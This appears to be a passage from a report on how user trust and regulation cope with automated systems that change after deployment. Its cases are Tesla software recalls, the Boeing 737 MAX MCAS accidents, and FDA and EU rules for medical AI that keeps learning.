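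Unexpected successes also caused trouble. When the aid did better early in the session than its cues indicated, simulated users later chose it more often in situations where it normally failed. A driver could make the same mistake if her lane-keeping system happened to handle faint markings well in the first weeks after an update.

Adding a useful cue did not immediately stop simulated users from choosing the aid when it would fail. Those who had learned with one cue and then received both chose it in almost 60% of these cases, compared with about half in the baseline simulation. Their old experiences, which lacked the second cue, still influenced their choices.

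In this model, users learn from the outcome of each search, so nobody has to know the aid's reliability in advance. But users must be able to see those outcomes, and a notice that the aid has changed does not alter their stored experiences. Lebiere and colleagues suggest using such a model to decide what information to show each user, but they have not yet run experiments with people to test its predictions about these disruptions.

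## Cars, aircraft and medical devices that change in service

In the experiments on warnings and confidence figures, the researchers controlled the machines and knew exactly what had changed. Outside the laboratory, users depend on what manufacturers choose, or are legally required, to tell them. US carmakers don't need a regulator's permission before sending new software to cars they have already sold. Aircraft makers need approval for a new design before it carries passengers, and makers of medical devices often need new approval for a significant change.

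### Trust during a first automated drive

Two German experiments measured people's trust during one motorway drive in a simulator. The car steered and overtook by itself, but people had to supervise it and take over when prompted. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. They rated their agreement with statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 7, before the drive and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres.

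The researchers compared two kinds of interruption. In a take-over request, the car reaches a limit its designers foresaw, such as a change of road type, and hands control back to the driver. In a malfunction, something goes wrong in conditions the car should handle. In the malfunction they studied, the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

Among the 15 people whose car never malfunctioned, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over the seven manoeuvres. The table shows how trust changed around each interruption, including malfunctions in the second experiment.

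| Interruption | Before | Just after | At the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second take-over request, no earlier malfunction (15 people) | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second take-over request, after a malfunction (16 people) | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Second experiment: malfunction without explanation (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
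| Second experiment: malfunction explained beforehand (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust recovered quickly after a malfunction but not after the second take-over request. The researchers took only one more rating after that request, so they could not tell whether the loss would last. Everyone also answered a longer questionnaire just after the point where the malfunction occurred in some drives. Trust dipped slightly then in some groups whose car had worked perfectly, so the questionnaire may have caused a little of the fall.

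In the second experiment, some of the 47 participants practised an emergency stop before driving and learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger one. This did not significantly lower their trust at the start, and their trust did not fall significantly when the malfunction occurred. But the groups were small, and the researchers did not directly test whether the informed and uninformed groups reacted differently. They also could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice.

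If the effect is real, explaining a weakness can stop a driver from overreacting to a failure she was told to expect. After an update, that explanation could make her underreact to a new one. Suppose the new software no longer stops for glare but sometimes stops because it has lost track of the road. She would see the same kind of emergency stop, assume glare had caused it and trust the car as much as before.

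### Updates to cars already on the road

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates later if it suspects a defect. Fortune (2021) quoted a letter in which NHTSA told Tesla that it must file a recall notice whenever it sends an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk. This duty depends on the update's purpose, not its size. Even a small fix for a dangerous fault requires a notice, but a company might not have to file one if it replaced all its lane-finding software to improve comfort.

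Software updates can quickly create a fault and quickly remove it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), Tesla's software version 2026.8.6 could leave the reversing camera's picture blank for up to 11 seconds after a car came out of sleep mode. Tesla noticed the problem in one of its own cars on 10 April 2026, stopped the release that day and began sending out a fix the next day. The recall covered 218,868 cars, and more than 99.92% of them had the fix by the May report. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

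Tesla planned to post letters to owners on 3 July, 83 days after it began correcting the fault. By then, nearly every letter would describe software that the owner's car no longer ran. Owners could also look up their car online, as Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* explains, but an owner who had noticed nothing had little reason to look. Tesla had found 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault, or about one claim or report for every 7,500 cars. Many drivers may never have encountered the fault in the short time their cars ran that version. Others may have seen a blank screen and not reported it.

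Correcting Tesla's Autopilot was less straightforward. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic, and drivers must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The regulator's *EA22002 Close Resume* concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software with larger alerts on some models, stricter attention checks and week-long suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

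Another part of the update dealt with mode confusion, when a driver is wrong about what the car is doing. If she accidentally overrides the automatic steering, it can switch off while cruise control keeps the car moving, and she may not realise that nobody is steering. Tesla added a setting that makes both functions stop together, so that the car slows noticeably. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, points out that this setting was off by default in cars already sold and that drivers could change it while driving. So two cars with the same software could respond differently to the same nudge on the wheel.

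NHTSA counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including five that followed an accidental override. In tests with the cabin camera covered, it also found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. It is impossible to tell from the 20 crashes whether the crash rate fell without knowing how far the cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures. It also asked why Tesla had later changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. Drivers who had learned when the updated car would warn them might have had to learn it again after that change.

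By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the Autopilot update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent result for a recall, but it doesn't measure how much safer the update made the cars.

Another investigation concerns a more basic change, in how the car senses the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is also a driver-assistance system, now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021. Tesla sent new and existing cars software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired the cameras. NHTSA found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software apparently failed to detect the problem or to warn the driver in time.

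Tesla began developing an improved version in June 2024. Tesla itself concluded that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The regulator then upgraded its investigation, which now covers more than three million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. A driver could have used the system for years in clear weather without learning how it would handle low sun.

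Figures from a whole fleet could make up for a driver's limited experience, but only if they are sound. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Markey, who wanted stricter regulation, also warned that such claims may affect how people use the system.

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation No. 156, which covers how carmakers manage software updates. Before an update is installed, the manufacturer must tell the user its purpose and any changes to the car's functions. This would help the driver with her lane-keeping system if the description is specific enough for her to know which habits to reconsider.

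### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing introduced the 737 MAX in 2017 as the successor to the 737 NG. Because the MAX was a version of the 737, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could assess it under the 737's existing approval and concentrate on what had changed. The FAA also agreed that 737 NG pilots could qualify for it with a computer-based course and no simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines, which affected how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the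 switches.

MCAS changed during development. Boeing first intended it for rare manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In 2016, before Boeing delivered the first aircraft, the FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to a 2020 investigation by the staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, those officials did not know about the extension to low speeds.

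On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a miscalibrated sensor had shown an angle about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain had over 5,000 hours of experience on 737s and the first officer had over 4,000.

Some of the pilots' experience worked against them. On the 737 NG, pulling back on the control column had always stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work even when a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard on the 737 MAX while MCAS was active.

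Pilots also had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to switch off the electric trim. But they had learned to expect continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped when they used the trim switches and started again seconds later. Speed trim, another system on older 737s, also moved the stabiliser by itself in normal flight, so an unexpected movement was not an obvious sign of a new function.

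The day before, the same aircraft had behaved the same way with a different crew, who switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. Afterwards, the captain reported that the speed trim system had been running in the wrong direction. He was right that something was wrong, but he attributed it to the only automatic function he knew of that seemed to fit.

Boeing had also relied too much on what pilots did in older aircraft. It assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In the real emergency, the crew had to deal with warnings about speed and altitude as well as the moving stabiliser.

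After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

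Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US safety board agreed that it was a cause but thought their report covered the crew's performance too briefly. Either way, knowing that a function exists does not guarantee that people can cope when it fails, and neither crew had practised this failure in a simulator.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once each time the angle of attack became too high. Pilots can now always counter it by pulling back on the column, so the new version fits their habits from older 737s much better than the original did. They must also train in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

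### Medical algorithms that stop learning

A locked algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, but a continuously learning one can change as it processes new patients, so the same scan might get a different answer next month. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who moved my scan?* that developers often switch off learning when a hospital starts to use a device, because they would otherwise have to seek approval again from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They almost always avoid retraining afterwards too, because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment.

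People can more easily learn how a locked device behaves. If a radiologist learns that it misses small wrist fractures, she can keep checking wrists herself. But locking also preserves the fault, and it does not prevent data drift as patients and scanners change.

Another way to limit the risk is to restrict what the device is allowed to do. Raz and colleagues describe ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays. In 2022 it became the first fully autonomous medical AI to receive the European CE mark. Its certificate allowed retraining after deployment, but the program is allowed to issue reports by itself only for healthy patients. Raz and colleagues suggest that letting it learn from all patients under a doctor's supervision could have shown how much the restriction reduces its usefulness.

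The FDA now offers manufacturers an alternative to locking, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and what benefits and risks it expects. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The guidance recommends that manufacturers tell users that the device has such a plan and what each update has changed.

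How well a plan protects users depends on the limits it sets. Suppose a plan allows any version that is right about at least 80 of 100 test patients. The update in the earlier compatibility example would pass with a score of 88, even though its ten new errors led the experienced doctor to make more mistakes until she relearned the aid's weaknesses. The manufacturer could rule out such an update by also limiting new errors, for example to two in 100.

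The version the manufacturer uses as a baseline also matters. If a plan let each version be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without violating the plan. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

### Gaps in the European rules

Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues compared the EU's Medical Device Regulation with 76 standards and guidance documents in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026). They found that the regulation is written for devices that stay the same after certification. It has no explicit procedure for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning, and it does not explain how manufacturers should handle updates based on new data. A significant change requires a new assessment, so manufacturers may prefer to leave the device unchanged.

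The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale, but Atmaca and colleagues note that it gives no details on how to watch for a gradual loss of accuracy. Existing standards provide some of this detail, though several are not specific to medicine. Manufacturers and assessors must therefore decide for themselves how large a decline should trigger action.

The EU AI Act, which applies alongside the device rules, deals with change more directly. It generally treats an AI-enabled medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it. Such a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as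 substantial modifications. As with the FDA's approach, a large change may therefore reach users without a new assessment if the manufacturer planned it well enough.

These duties have not begun yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

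### What clinicians want to know

*Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public workshop on AI-enabled devices that the FDA held in 2021. Patients and healthcare providers both asked to be told when a device's performance changed. Providers also wanted to know about modifications and malfunctions, and to have a reliable way to report problems themselves. Insurers and other payors worried about covering algorithms that continue to learn. Manufacturers thought their manuals, training and existing contacts with users were sufficient.

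Providers also said they would like to trust a device without reviewing in detail whether it suited their patients. This is reasonable for busy clinicians, but it makes them depend on the regulator and the manufacturer to detect changes. The workshop recorded what people wanted and did not test whether notices would improve their decisions.

Hospitals learn much of what they need to know about these devices by using them. Raz and colleagues, studying hospitals under FDA rules, describe physicians acting as the "AI's QA testers", who discover where a tool works well and where its factory settings produce too many alarms. Manufacturers sometimes appoint enthusiasts among the staff to help. Raz and colleagues call this attitude "use first, trust later" and argue that it needs systematic monitoring.

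They also found that teams adopted AI more readily where they already followed formal procedures. For example, hospitals let software detect strokes on scans and alert staff, but clinicians sometimes avoided its chat function for recording their consultations with each other. These observations come from ongoing fieldwork and don't include figures on how common each response is, but they suggest that users extend trust to one function at a time.

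Manufacturers usually run automated tests before they release a new version. In *Holistic Human-Serving Digitization of Health Care Needs Integrated Automated System-Level Assessment Tools*, Welzel, Cotte and colleagues (2023) point out that manufacturers rarely repeat full tests with real users after minor changes, and that many minor changes add up to a major one. If each of 12 updates changed a device's advice for a different 2% of patients, the advice would have changed for 24% of patients in total. Doctors could then be using a substantially different device, even though no single update had seemed large enough to justify testing it with them.

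### Freezing, planning ahead and testing again

The rules for cars and medical devices differ in how far they favor keeping a system predictable over letting it improve, and in what users must accept without proof.

| Approach | Advantage for the user | What the user has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Her knowledge of its weaknesses stays useful | Current conditions still resemble those in the original tests |
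| Approve a range of changes in advance | Improvements arrive sooner | The limits cover what matters in her work, and the manufacturer keeps to them |
| Test again after each significant change | Someone has examined the version she uses | The tests resemble her use, and untested "minor" changes really are minor |
| Release first and recall if necessary | Corrections can arrive within a day | The manufacturer tested well, and someone will notice a fault before it harms her |

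The safest approach depends partly on how quickly people would notice a harmful update. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic aid on 500 patients a month, and a new version should produce two more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If a regulator tests it for six months first, the hospital misses 60 correct diagnoses. If the hospital installs it at once and it instead produces ten fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, the hospital loses 150 if it takes three months to notice. With these invented figures, waiting is better if the chance of a harmful update is above about 29%.

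If the hospital would notice within a month, it would lose only 50 correct diagnoses, and waiting would be better only if the chance of harm was above about 55%. This counts every diagnosis equally, so waiting would be justified at a much lower chance of harm if the fault could kill patients. Good monitoring can still replace some testing before release, but only for faults that show up quickly. Drivers can see that a reversing camera has gone blank the first time it happens, but pilots had no chance to notice MCAS until a sensor failed.

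Welzel and colleagues propose building standard questionnaires into medical software, so that hospitals could collect reports from staff and patients across many devices and pass them to regulators. They admit that frequent pop-up surveys would irritate clinicians and could distract them. The questionnaires would also depend on people noticing problems, so a device that gave plausible but mistaken advice might still get good ratings.
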